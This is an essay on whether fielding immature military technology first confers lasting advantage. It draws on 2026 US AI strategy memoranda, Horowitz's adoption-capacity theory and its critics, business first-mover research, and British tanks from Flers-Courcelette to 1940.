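# Whether fielding immature military technology first confers lasting advantage

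## What is the claim that fielding first matters, and how would one test it?

A state that fields a new weapon before its rivals may win battles with it, deter an attack, or at least worry the other side. Military historians have long asked whether the benefit lasts, and the answer matters to governments deciding how long to test a weapon before giving it to troops. Officials who want to move fast usually argue that a rival will otherwise field the weapon first. Their critics reply that a later adopter can learn from the first mover's mistakes and then field something better. Today the argument is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI) and focuses on the United States and China.

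### The official claim

The current American version of the claim dates from 9 January 2026, when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself. Hegseth described military AI as a race that will continue for the foreseeable future and concluded that "speed wins". He told senior officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". In AI, alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it want. Hegseth did not define the term, and he gave no estimate of either risk in the unclassified text.

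Much of the memorandum deals with obstacles. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers", along with limits on data sharing, network security approvals, contracting and hiring, and he asked officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also ordered the creation of a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. C. Todd Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the official account of a speech Hegseth gave on the strategy the same month, reports that the department now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks" and that the board's team can take whatever it cannot waive to the deputy secretary. The team sits under the under secretary for research and engineering, who also sets policy for part of the testing system and so writes some of the rules that the board can waive.

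The statutory limit on the board is narrow. Under the U.S. Code's *Test and Evaluation* chapter, a major weapon program may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing, and a study based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count. Because the rule limits production, the department may still send a system to operational units before that testing is complete, but the test director must then report to Congress as soon as practicable. The rule also covers only major acquisition programs for weapon systems. A commercial language model that staff reach through a website does not easily fit that description, so for much military AI the duty to test probably rests on policy, which the board can waive.

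The memorandum fits a wider pattern. In May 2025 the Secretary ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to drop every function not required by law and to cut civilian staff, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a briefing from the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* has a heading on reducing test oversight, but it also promises more ranges, equipment and testers, so the aim seems to be faster testing and not simply less of it. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum called for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also made assurance, meaning evidence that a system is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Jordan Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) points out that the memorandum made no particular office responsible for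 assurance and directed no money to it.

Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, made a bolder claim in November 2019 in *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. He predicted that the first country to harness AI would keep a decisive edge in war "for many, many years". He compared the contest to the space race, in which whoever arrives first dominates. But the comparison weakens his claim, because the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in 1957, and Esper had to "set aside Sputnik" to count the United States as first. Earlier in the same speech, he had described the United States coming second and then overtaking the Soviet Union. After Sputnik went up, he said, the Americans rallied, founded NASA and the defence research agency DARPA, and took control of the race.

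Hegseth and Esper also make slightly different claims. Esper describes a race with a finish line, while Hegseth describes a continuing one and wants the department to push out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. That more or less concedes that any single lead will be short. The difference affects how much a delay for testing matters. If the first to arrive holds the advantage for decades, a few months of tests matter only when the rival is a few months behind. If leads are short, each month of testing uses up a larger share of one, but being first is also worth less.

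### What counts as being first

Being "first" can refer to any of four events. Invention produces the first working version of an idea. A demonstration shows that it works under conditions its makers have chosen. Fielding gives the system to operational units for real use. Military innovation is a significant change in how a force fights, with or without new technology.

The aircraft carrier shows how invention can differ from innovation. The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022), a summary of work by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck, credits the British navy with inventing the carrier, with HMS Furious in 1917. The innovation came between the wars, when field experiments, war games and the urging of naval aviators persuaded American officers to see the carrier as a mobile airfield rather than a spotter for battleships. The United States and Japan both built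 on British experience and used carriers to much greater effect. William Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official for industrial policy, makes a similar distinction in a taxonomy of defence terms, treating invention as one input and defining innovation by the resulting capability.

Esper's word "harness" could mean either fielding AI or changing how a force fights so that AI works for it. If he means the second, his claim is plausible, but it doesn't support fielding anything early and untested. Britain, for example, had the first aircraft carrier but was not the first to change how its navy fought to make good use of one.

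The first mover is the state that fields a technology before its rivals do. A fast follower adopts it soon afterwards and can learn from the first mover's successes and mistakes. A technology is immature if it enters service before anyone knows, from realistic testing, how reliable it is, what its limits are and how best to use it. Maturity in this sense depends more on knowledge than on quality, so a mediocre radio whose faults every operator knows is more mature than an excellent one straight from the laboratory.

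Realistic testing also needs some unpacking. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes three kinds:

- Developmental testing, by contractors and the government, gives engineers feedback on the design before initial production or deployment.
- Operational testing, by the government, examines whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions, before full-rate production or deployment.
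- Live-fire testing examines how well a system configured for combat survives hits, and how much damage it does.

For an imaginary AI tool that picks out armoured vehicles in drone video, developmental tests would measure how often it is right on a set of recorded images. Operational tests would give it to an ordinary, tired crew while a simulated enemy jams the link and hides its vehicles under nets, and would record whether the crew finds more real targets than it did without the tool. A tool can pass the developmental tests and still fail the operational ones. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wrote of its work in fiscal year 2015 that early-stage testing can miss significant problems that later appear in realistic settings, and that this had happened in previous years too.

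A lead is the time during which one side has a usable capability that its rival can neither match nor counter. It begins only once units can rely on the system, which may be some time after they receive it. An advantage is lasting if it continues after the rival has a copy or a countermeasure, meaning equipment or tactics that make the weapon less effective. This standard is demanding, but it fits Esper's phrase "many, many years." Many leads that don't meet it are still worth having, because a war may start and finish before the rival has a copy.

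### Five quantities

The argument for skipping tests depends on the answers to five separate questions: how much time skipping them saves, how large the resulting advantage is, how long it lasts, whether a war or crisis occurs while it lasts, and how much harm the undiscovered defects do.

There are decent figures for the time saved, at least for conventional weapons. GAO found that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for a comparable group in 2019. Program offices often blame testing. DOT&E (2014) reviewed 115 programs with delays of six months to 15 years and found that problems conducting the tests contributed to the delay in 26 of them. The most common contributor was a performance problem found in testing. DOT&E was judging its own work, but outside auditors largely agree. GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal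 mine" for programs that started from unrealistic plans. GAO's earlier *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) reported that the military services could name 42 programs with significant disputes over operational testing, out of 454 that DOT&E had overseen in five years, and judged the added cost and delay to be limited.

These numbers count only slippage against a schedule, so they leave out the months already set aside for testing, which a force would also save by skipping it. They also come mostly from weapon programs that run for a decade. Three months of trials are a small part of a 12-year program but would be a large share of the useful life of an AI model, and Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. The time-saving argument is therefore weak for ships and aircraft and a good deal stronger for software. In both cases, though, the delay after a test uncovers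 a fault is the time engineers spend repairing it, so a force that skips the test saves that time by leaving the fault in place.

The size of the advantage depends on how much the new system adds to the force's existing capabilities and how many units actually use it. Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends much more on how broadly a force integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first. On their view, an excellent model used only in a few early-adopter offices gives almost no advantage, no matter when it arrived.

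How long the edge lasts depends on what prompts the rival to develop a matching weapon. Suppose a force could field a weapon untested in year two or tested in year three. If the rival will have its own version in year five whatever the force does, skipping the tests gives a lead of three years instead of two. If the rival starts work only when it sees the weapon in use, and then needs three years, the lead is three years either way, and skipping the tests only makes it start a year earlier.

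If the untested weapon needs a year in service before units have found and fixed the faults that testing would have caught, the gain disappears in the first case. In the second, the force ends up with a two-year lead, a year less than if it had tested. Much of the disagreement about first-mover advantage is over which case better fits a given technology.

Then there is the chance that anyone will need the weapon in the time gained. Let *p* be the probability that a war or crisis comes before a tested version would have been ready. Let *E* be what the edge is worth if it does come, *W* the damage that hidden defects do in that war, and *P* the costs that fall whether or not there is a war, such as accidents in training, refits, and operators who stop trusting the system. Fielding early pays when

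*p* × (*E* − *W*) > *P*

If *W* is larger than *E*, fielding first is never worthwhile. If *p* is 5 per cent, the net gain in war has to be more than 20 times the peacetime cost. One can read Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks as if the country were at war as setting *p* to one, which makes a lot of rough equipment worth having.

He could fairly reply that no one knows in advance when *p* will jump. Within two months of the memorandum the United States was bombing Iran, and Kane and Chaudhry report that the military used an AI model to help generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But Iran is not the rival anyone has in mind when they talk about an AI race, so the episode is better evidence of the chance of some war than of the chance of the war in which the lead is supposed to matter.

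The cost of defects is the hardest of the five to estimate beforehand, because testing is how one would find it out. Skipping tests therefore means guessing at *W* and *P*.

### Which cases to trust

Historical cases could supply the missing numbers, but the ones people remember are a biased sample. Kendrick Kuo (2022), in *Dangerous Changes*, disputes the assumption that innovation makes a force more effective. He says scholars have built nearly all their theories of military innovation on changes that improved performance. He cites Stephen Rosen's influential *Winning the Next War* (1991), which left out harmful innovations because Rosen, after an extensive search, had found no clear-cut case in the American military. A reader of that literature could easily conclude that bold early adoption works, because scholars mostly picked cases where it did.

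People who favour more testing also have their favourite examples. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), Congress created the operational test office in 1983 in response to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and to the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which embarrassed the Army in trials. Soldiers discovered the rifle's faults in combat, while testers discovered the gun's. Nobody retells the uneventful cases, such as a radio that entered service a year early and worked well enough, or a fault that a test crew found and a contractor fixed within months. Both sides' examples also tend to leave out weapons that never saw a war.

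A harder problem is that the states that rush are often already in trouble. Kuo argues that innovation is most likely to do harm when a state's commitments have outgrown its resources, because an overstretched force cuts existing capabilities to pay for new ones before it has clear evidence that they work. A government that is losing a war has even more reason to send half-finished weapons to the front, and it will probably lose anyway, so its defeat doesn't show that fielding them early did harm. Similarly, early fielding can get undue credit when a rich and well-organised state fields something early and wins for reasons that have little to do with timing.

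Whether a side won or lost is therefore a poor measure of whether fielding first helped. It is better to ask what the weapon did in the months before the enemy matched or countered it, and what would have happened if it had been fielded after one more round of testing. That comparison is more useful than one with no weapon, which would justify almost any rush, or one with a flawless later version, which would justify almost none. The later version may also arrive after the fighting has ended, so a useful case needs at least three dates: when units first used the weapon, when the rival first had a working answer, and when the war ended.

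## What do theories of military innovation say about going first?

How soon a rival finds an effective response depends partly on how hard the new weapon is to adopt. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) bases a theory of first-mover advantage on this difficulty. He calls the theory adoption-capacity theory, after a state's capacity to pay for an innovation and reorganise its forces to use it.

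### Why slow spread helps the first mover

In Horowitz's account, an innovation starts to spread at its "demonstration point", when a first mover's action shows other states roughly what it can do. For the atomic bomb, this was Hiroshima. Other states can then try to adopt the innovation, try to counter it, or respond through diplomacy by allying against the first mover, siding with it or staying neutral, according to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*. How many adopt it, and how quickly, depends on money and organisation.

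Financial intensity is the cost of adopting a technology, mainly the price of each unit. The cost falls when civilians want the same technology, because companies then pay for much of the development. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of railways, which let nineteenth-century armies mass troops faster than ever. Merchants wanted railways too, so dense networks spread and no state could keep an advantage in them for long. Very few states have copied stealth aircraft, which are expensive and complex and have no civilian market.

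Organisational capital is a force's ability to change how it works. Horowitz estimates it from how broadly the force defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has gone without a lost war or a change of regime. Old, settled organisations with a narrow idea of their main task score low. Resistance is strongest when an innovation threatens the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

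The more money and reorganisation an innovation requires, the fewer states adopt it and the longer they take. That delay gives the first mover a lasting edge, so being first is worth little if rivals can adopt quickly. Expensive innovations shift the balance of power towards states that are already rich, while cheap ones threaten them. Innovations that require a lot of reorganisation give the longest leads, presumably because a rival can buy ships more easily than it can develop a navy able to use them. Horowitz rates aircraft carriers high on both requirements and battleships in the middle on both. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require little reorganisation, while suicide bombing costs little but requires a great deal of reorganisation.

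One complication matters a lot for early fielding: reorganising is slow for the first mover too. Counting from the day units first receive the weapon, let *R* be the time until they can rely on it, *M* the time until the rival can match it, and *C* the time until the rival can counter it. Then

lead = (the smaller of *M* and *C*) − *R*

Horowitz's theory is mainly about *M*, the time a military needs to learn to use an innovation. An innovation that requires a lot of reorganisation increases *M*, but it also increases *R*, the time a rival needs to copy it. It need not affect *C*, the time a rival needs to counter it. Suppose a navy needs eight years to learn to use a new kind of ship, and its rival needs fifteen years to copy the ship but only ten to build submarines that can sink it. The navy's lead lasts two years, from when it has learned to use the ship until the rival can sink it.

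### The aircraft carrier

Britain had the hardware first. In August 1917 Squadron Commander Ernest Dunning landed a plane on the moving HMS Furious by sideslipping past its funnel and bridge. He did it twice and drowned on the third attempt, according to Invention & Technology's *How They Got Planes On Ship*. The Admiralty then converted the hull of an unfinished Italian liner into HMS Argus, which had an unobstructed flight deck. Horowitz dates the invention of the carrier to 1918, the year Argus joined the fleet.

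The first American carrier, USS Langley, followed in 1922. Its builders intended it as "no more than an experiment", and Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation* finds that it had no major technical improvements over British designs. But the Americans used it to work out tactics and doctrine. Horowitz attributes the British treatment of carriers as spotters to the Royal Navy's world-leading skill with battleships. American and Japanese officers had less invested in the battleship. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* also describes the three navies as having similar technological opportunities, but finds that the British failed to adapt their command structure and doctrine.

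Britain's lead in hardware therefore lasted about four years, nearly all of them peaceful, and ended 17 years before the next great naval war began. In the terms used above, the rivals' *M* ran out before Britain's *R* did. The case gives little support for getting equipment first and more for experimenting early, which the Americans did with a ship no better than its British predecessors.

Horowitz blames the British lag on attachment to the battleship, but there are other explanations. *Naval Air Operation*, a study of carrier operations in the Second World War, cites the historian Geoffrey Till for the view that Britain's strategic environment accounts for much of it, and adds that interwar disarmament also hurt Britain. A navy may change slowly because its likely wars give it less reason to hurry. The war itself also drove much of the carrier's development. The Association for Asian Studies'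 *Passing the Baton* argues that the carrier matured only in the fight between Japan and the United States, in less than four years, and asks whether it would have displaced the battleship without that war.

The theory predicts well who copied American carrier warfare after 1945. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and in 2018 Horowitz judged that China, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent. Most navies never tried. According to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* of his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz found that far more countries chose to counter the carrier with submarines and anti-ship missiles than to adopt carrier warfare. So *M* was very long and *C* much shorter, and a count of foreign carriers overstates how safe the American lead was.

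The same review describes how Britain weakened its own position by moving first. HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, was so superior that it made older battleships obsolete. Newer naval powers such as Germany had no large old fleet to rebuild or abandon, so after an initial period of inferiority they gained on Britain.

### Does the theory survive a statistical test?

Only three navies built large carrier fleets between the wars, which is too few for statistics, but suicide bombing offers many more cases. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, treated it as a military innovation that costs little but forces a group to change how it recruits and trains. Established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, and the Palestine Liberation Organization adopted it late. Al-Qaeda had few fixed habits, and it sent operatives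 to Hezbollah to learn the method before it bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998. Of the 233 groups in Horowitz's data, 41 adopted the tactic, and younger groups were more likely to do so.

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli challenged this result in 2014 in *The spread of military innovations*. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and they answered him in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (Gilli and Gilli 2015). Their most damaging objection is to how he measured a group's age. He subtracted its founding year from 2006, whether or not the group still existed, so one that formed in 1983 and lasted a single year counts as 23 years old. The variable in effect records when a group began, and 18 of the 41 adopters began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. We cannot tell from the data whether those groups adopted suicide bombing because they were more flexible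 or because they formed when it was the obvious thing to do.

They also objected that Horowitz treated every group that did not adopt suicide attacks as unable to. To account for motive, they added a measure of how heavily armoured each group's enemy was, reasoning that a group facing a stronger army has more use for the tactic. The theory's key variable then lost statistical significance at the 5 per cent level in seven of nine models. When they measured rigidity by a group's size instead of its age, size had either no effect or a positive one, although the theory would predict a negative one.

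Horowitz defended using the founding date because his theory depends on whether a group formed before suicide bombing appeared in the early 1980s. He ran new tests with a different measure of age and without the groups that had dissolved before 1987. He also criticised the armour measure, arguing that suicide bombers mostly hit fixed targets such as police stations, which tanks do little to protect, and that the data stop in 2001. The Gillis replied that about 77 per cent of suicide attacks hit security or political targets, which are usually well guarded, and that his new tests still could not separate flexible groups from groups that 9/11 had produced.

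They are probably right on that last point, though their own measure of motive is crude. They do not reject the theory for states, and in separate work on drones they found that organisational obstacles do slow the spread of weapons. Their criticism still matters for states, because a rival that has not copied a weapon may not have wanted it yet. A lead can vanish much faster if the rival was uninterested than if it was unable to copy the weapon. An article in the Yale Review of International Studies makes a related criticism. It notes that North Korea built nuclear weapons despite its poverty, and that organisational capital is so hard to observe that it is tempting to infer it from successful adoption, which makes the argument circular.

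### What business research adds

Horowitz cites research on companies to support the link between slow spread and lasting advantage. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, identified three ways a pioneering firm can gain. It may stay ahead in technology through experience, patents or research, it may acquire scarce assets before its rivals can, or its customers may find switching brands costly. Later entrants can free-ride on the pioneer's spending, wait until it is clear what works, enter with a newer technology, and exploit the pioneer's reluctance to change.

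Early studies found that pioneers had high market shares, averaging about 30 per cent. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that the surveys behind these figures had left out failed companies and let successful ones call themselves pioneers. In one database, 52 per cent of firms called themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used articles and books written while each market was young, covering about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and identified the first firm to sell in each of 36 categories.

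Of those 36 pioneers, 17 (47 per cent) had failed, and only four still led their markets. The average market share of all 36 was 10 per cent, counting failures as zero. In the categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years. Failure was much more common in durable goods (12 of 18) than in nondurable goods (5 of 18), which Golder and Tellis attribute to faster technological change. They chose seven of the 36 categories because the pioneer was famous, which should, if anything, have made pioneers look more successful.

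The firms that led during a market's early growth did far better than the pioneers. Only 8 per cent of them failed, their market share averaged 28 per cent, and they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. This comparison is partly circular, because a firm counts as an early leader only if it has already beaten its rivals. It shows that pioneers often lose to later entrants, but not that a firm would do better by waiting.

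Later research also casts doubt on the benefits of going first. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* quotes Lieberman's conclusion that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". It also describes a study of European mobile phone companies, in which the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

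Only some of the sources of first-mover advantage in business apply to war. Learning from experience clearly does, as the long failure to copy American carriers suggests. Patents do not bind an enemy, though secrecy can partly protect a weapon from being copied until it is used. A state can sometimes take scarce assets first, such as bases or specialists, but Lieberman (2010) notes in *First Mover Advantage* that this seldom gives a large advantage even in business. Switching costs mostly do not apply, because the enemy is not a customer. They may discourage allies who buy the first mover's equipment from changing suppliers, but they can also discourage the first mover from replacing its own early design.

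All four of the follower's advantages in business also apply to military technology, and spying makes free-riding easier. Stolen technology, for example, helped the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb. A military pioneer also faces an enemy trying to defeat its technology, a problem few companies have.

On the other hand, wars end, so a temporary lead may be enough. Golder and Tellis count a firm that leads its market for five years and then collapses as a failure, but a state that leads for five years and wins a decisive war in the third may have got all it wanted. Their 47 per cent failure rate therefore cannot be used to estimate how often early fielding fails, though their warning about samples that contain only survivors still applies.

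### Betting the old force on the new one

A failed start-up loses its investors' money, but a military that bets on an unproven capability may also lose a proven one. Kuo describes how this happens in overstretched forces. Such a service gambles that a new capability will close the gap between its commitments and its resources, sets overly ambitious goals for it, and cuts older capabilities to pay for it. In war, the service discovers that the new capability cannot do the job alone, and the enemy exploits the weaknesses left by the cuts. Kuo's main case is British armour between the wars.

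Replacing an old capability with an untested one can leave a force worse off, even when the new weapon is promising. Suppose, for illustration, that the old capability is worth 10, and the new one is worth 15 if it works and 2 if it doesn't, with even odds. A force that switches immediately can expect a value of 8.5, which is less than it started with. A force that tests first, and switches only if the new weapon works, can expect 12.5, minus the expense of testing and the value lost to delay.

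The danger Kuo describes comes from fielding something immature instead of a proven capability. Fielding it alongside the old force is much safer, if the state can afford both. The American navy, for example, kept its battleships while it experimented with the carrier Langley. The overstretched services Kuo describes are the least able to do this and under the most pressure to hurry. His argument is also a useful corrective to Horowitz's, in which established militaries mostly err by changing too little.

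Andrew Krepinevich, a defence analyst and retired American army officer, worries more about the state that waits. In *The Origins of Victory* (2023) he argues that some innovations overturn the existing way of fighting, and that the military which masters the new way first gains a great advantage while its rivals face serious danger. His cases include the British navy before the First World War, German armoured warfare and the American carriers. These cases show how large the advantage can be, but they are successes chosen because they mattered, so they cannot show how often a bold gamble succeeds. The American navy also mastered the carrier without having built the first one, so the military Krepinevich counts as first has often adopted the equipment soon after someone else. In his earlier essay *Cavalry to Computer* (1994), he also concedes that the competitive advantages of such revolutions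 have become increasingly short-lived.

The historian Richard Overy gives reasons to doubt that mastering a method first decides wars between great powers. In *Why the Allies Won* (1995), he argues that neither better weapons nor greater resources made the Allied victory inevitable. He gives much of the credit to the Allies' ability to mass-produce equipment, hold their coalition together and reform their forces after early defeats. The Red Army's reforms drew on German methods. Germany's early mastery brought spectacular victories, but its enemies survived long enough to learn. Krepinevich could answer that France fell before it could learn. An early edge is worth most against an enemy that can be defeated before it adapts.

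### Horowitz's fork for AI

In his 2018 article, Horowitz applied adoption-capacity theory to AI. He described AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine, that can go into many weapons but is not itself a weapon. He concluded that how long a lead lasts depends on where the militarily useful versions of AI come from.

Leads that come from commercial AI will be short, because companies sell their products abroad, competitors imitate them, and researchers publish their methods. Google, for instance, opened its TensorFlow machine-learning software to the public in 2015. Horowitz expected countries such as Singapore, Germany and Brazil to produce leaders or fast followers, and thought that militaries with AI of similar quality might go back to competing on numbers. The advantage would then go to whoever organised and trained best around tools that everyone had.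 His extreme example is the Battle of France in 1940, where both sides had tanks, radios and aircraft but the Germans had a better idea of how to combine them.

If the important uses are purely military, leads could be much longer. An algorithm that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed may have no civilian equivalent to copy. Even image recognition, which has civilian versions, needs protection in the field against jamming, hacking and deception. Very expensive computing would also lengthen leads by shutting out all but the richest states and companies. Horowitz points out, however, that a trained algorithm is software, needs far less computing to run than to create, and spreads more easily once it exists. That makes computing the weakest of these barriers, since a rival that cannot afford to train an algorithm might still steal one.

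Horowitz considered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task, and wrote before general-purpose language models were in wide use. But his point that leads are shortest in commercial technology applies easily to Hegseth's order to field new commercial models within 30 days. Rivals can already study a model by the time the order applies to it. Any lasting edge would have to come from what units learn about using the model, and fielding it quickly helps only to the extent that it speeds up that learning.

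States feel pressure to hurry on both branches, because they fear falling behind for good if AI spreads slowly and have to race just to keep up if it spreads fast. Progress in AI is also harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so each side tends to assume the worst about the other. But Horowitz argues that a faster adopter could gain an advantage on the military branch only if the algorithms work as designed. He expects operators to use them only if they are at least as effective or reliable as existing equipment.

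## Why did Britain's early start with tanks not last?

Britain sent tanks into battle in September 1916, a year and a half before Germany fielded any of its own. The machines were slow and unreliable, and hardly anyone knew how to fight beside them, but by 1918 they were helping the Allies win. In May 1940 the German army, which the Treaty of Versailles had barred from owning tanks, used them to break through in France and drive the British off the continent. The evidence only partly supports reading this as a pioneer losing to a follower.

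### The attack at Flers-Courcelette

The British army attacked between the villages of Flers and Courcelette on 15 September 1916, two and a half months into the Battle of the Somme. It allotted 49 Mark I tanks to the attack and kept ten more, all mechanically unfit, in reserve. A Mark I weighed about 28 tons and moved at no more than four miles an hour, according to the historian Jankowski in *The first tanks and the Battle of Somme*.

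The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers* gives the usual count, in which 32 of the 49 tanks reached the start line and 18 went into action. Of the other 14 at the start line, nine broke down and five got stuck. Nine of the 18 that went into action got ahead of the infantry. The other nine never caught up but helped clear positions where Germans were still holding out.

Several accounts, including the National Army Museum's *Attack of the tanks*, say that only 15 tanks went forward, probably because of a subtraction error. According to *The Battle of Flers-Courcelette, 1916*, 17 tanks never reached the front line, 22 did, and seven of those failed to work at zero hour, which leaves 15. But if 17 of the 49 tanks never reached the front line, 32 did, and 25 set off after the seven failures. That fits well enough with 18 reaching the fighting. A tank-by-tank reconstruction, *15 September 1916*, combined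 with Clash of Steel's figures for two more divisions, puts 34 at the start. The same sources add up to 51 tanks allotted, so they may count one or two twice.

The attack gained about 2,500 yards on a three-mile front and took both villages, but it did not break through. Douglas Haig, the British commander, asked for as many more tanks as possible. He exaggerated their effect, saying that "wherever the tanks advanced, we took our objectives", and that where they did not, the attack failed. *15 September 1916* records that the infantry captured Martinpuich without any of the tanks assigned to the afternoon attack. The attack also had about twice as many guns per yard of front as the disastrous one of 1 July, according to History of War's *Battle of Flers-Courcelette, 15-22 September 1916*. It is therefore hard to say how much of the ground gained was due to the tanks, although one led the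 infantry up the main street of Flers.

The tanks also did some harm. They were so slow that they had to start ahead of the infantry, and the gunners left lanes in their barrage to let them through. Because the tanks were sent against the strongest German positions, the lanes left some of these unshelled. If the tank then broke down, the infantry faced intact machine guns. In the 6th Division's sector only one tank reached the start line, and Clash of Steel reports that it fired on British troops before turning back short of fuel. The infantry there attacked for hours against uncut wire and gained nothing.

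### Whether to wait

Some of the men preparing the tanks had wanted to use them differently. In June 1916 Lieutenant Colonel J. Brough wrote *Notes on Tactics for Tanks* for a planned force of 150 tanks. He wanted to use them all in one zone, 150 to 200 yards apart, and thought it unwise to send them in "driblets". Haig's own staff argued for waiting until there were enough for a mass attack. Winston Churchill, an early promoter of the tank, complained that "my poor land battleships have been let off prematurely on a petty scale" (quoted in History Learning's *The Battle of Flers*).

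Haig thought the German defences on the Somme were close to breaking, and winter was coming. The Spectator (1956) judged that headquarters, believing this, could hardly have held back any weapon. History of War adds that the argument for waiting assumed the September attack would fail; if it was going to succeed, the Somme was the place to use the tanks.

Haig was wrong to expect a breakthrough, though he had to decide before he could know that. His case was weaker in assuming that 49 tanks, working in twos and threes across several miles, would make the difference. Using them gave away the secret while adding fairly little to a very large attack.

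His defenders argue more persuasively that the army needed the practice. One officer called the debut "a very valuable try-out", and Jankowski agrees that coordinating tanks with infantry, artillery and aircraft took experience more than theory. But the army could have learned some of this at home. The first Mark I tanks had reached their crews only in June. A long drive over rough ground in England would have shown that many of them soon broke down, and an exercise with infantry and gunners might have exposed the problem with the barrage. The army would have learned much less from trials at home about how the Germans would respond or how tanks would cope with weeks of shelling and rain.

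### From the Somme to Cambrai

At the Ancre in November 1916, the British put the tanks behind the infantry, which allowed the gunners to fire an unbroken barrage. The National Army Museum quotes instructions that the infantry "will not wait for the tanks". This solved one problem, but most of the tanks got stuck in the mud. At Bullecourt the following April, nine of W. H. L. Watson's eleven tanks took direct hits and the other two went missing, as he recalled in *A Company of Tanks*. The tanks fared badly again in the mud of the third battle of Ypres that summer.

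Tanks had their first large-scale success at Cambrai on 20 November 1917. About 360 of the newer Mark IV tanks attacked together on firmer ground, with no earlier bombardment to warn the Germans. They worked in threes and dropped bundles of brushwood into the trenches so that others could cross. They broke through the German lines and advanced several miles. Near the village of Flesquières, however, the tanks got too far ahead of their infantry, and German field guns destroyed many of them. The British had too few reserves to exploit the gap, and a German counterattack took back much of the ground. By 1918 British commanders were planning attacks that used tanks together with infantry, artillery and aircraft.

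The Germans responded to the tank's early debut by issuing armour-piercing bullets and, in 1918, the first anti-tank rifle, which could penetrate 22 millimetres of armour at 100 metres. The Mark I's armour was at most 12 millimetres thick. The Western Front Association's *General J.F.C. Fuller* says the Germans at Cambrai had trained special crews to fire 77-millimetre guns at tanks, but History of War finds no successful anti-tank measures in place there after 14 months of warning. The two accounts could both be right if the preparations were good in a few places and poor along most of the front, which is roughly how the battle went.

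Jankowski and History of War both suggest that the tanks' poor performance on the Somme helped Britain, because it persuaded the German command that tanks had no future. German staff officers claimed that their infantry laughed at the tanks. By the armistice Germany could field only 45 tanks against the Allies' 3,500. Complacency was probably not the only reason, since blockaded Germany was also short of steel and factory space. Even if the argument is right, it is a poor reason to field an unready weapon. Haig did not intend the tanks to perform badly, and a rival that sees a weapon fail may just as easily work out how to fix it.

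British crews received their first tanks in June 1916, and the army could rely on them in a large attack from about the Battle of Cambrai in November 1917, so *R* was around 17 months. Germany never came close to matching the British tank force before the war ended a year later. The lead therefore lasted about a year if only a matching force could end it, and less wherever German guns could already stop the tanks. This was a short lead, but it came in the last year of a war that Britain won.

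It is less clear whether waiting would have made Britain's lead last longer. A first attack in 1917 with several hundred tanks would have taken the Germans completely by surprise, but the crews and methods would have been untested in battle, and the attack might have repeated the mistakes of Flers on a larger scale.

### The tanks of May 1940

In 1940 the Germans had fewer tanks than their enemies, and most were worse. *WWII Myths* (2013), which takes its figures from two standard histories, counts 2,582 German tanks on 10 May and 4,204 Allied ones. The Allied figure includes 330 British tanks still on their way to France and about 40 Dutch armoured vehicles. More than half of the German tanks were Panzer Is, which carried only two machine guns, or Panzer IIs, which had a 20-millimetre gun. According to Ng's *The Twenty Years Armistice and the “Mechanical Force”*, France's SOMUA S-35 and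 Char B1 had thicker armour and better guns than even the best German tanks.

The comparison looks very different once it takes in how each army grouped its tanks:

| | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks at the front | 2,582 | 3,254 |
| Armoured and light mechanised divisions | 10 | 6 |
| Tanks in those divisions | about 2,500 | about 1,000 |

France spread most of its tanks among the infantry in separate battalions. Very few of the tanks had radios, and a French tank commander also had to aim and fire the gun, which left him little attention for what other tanks were doing. Ng describes French armoured divisions that ran out of fuel or were scattered over several railway stations when they arrived for counterattacks. A German panzer division had its own motorised infantry, artillery, engineers and anti-tank guns, which had trained with the tanks before the war.

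The French and German armies also commanded their forces differently. After the losses of the First World War, the French adopted "methodical battle", in which senior officers set the pace of an advance and decided where the artillery would fire. This saved lives in a slow, planned attack but worked badly when German tanks crossed the river Meuse at Sedan and the French had to improvise a response within hours. German officers were used to acting on their own judgement when plans changed.

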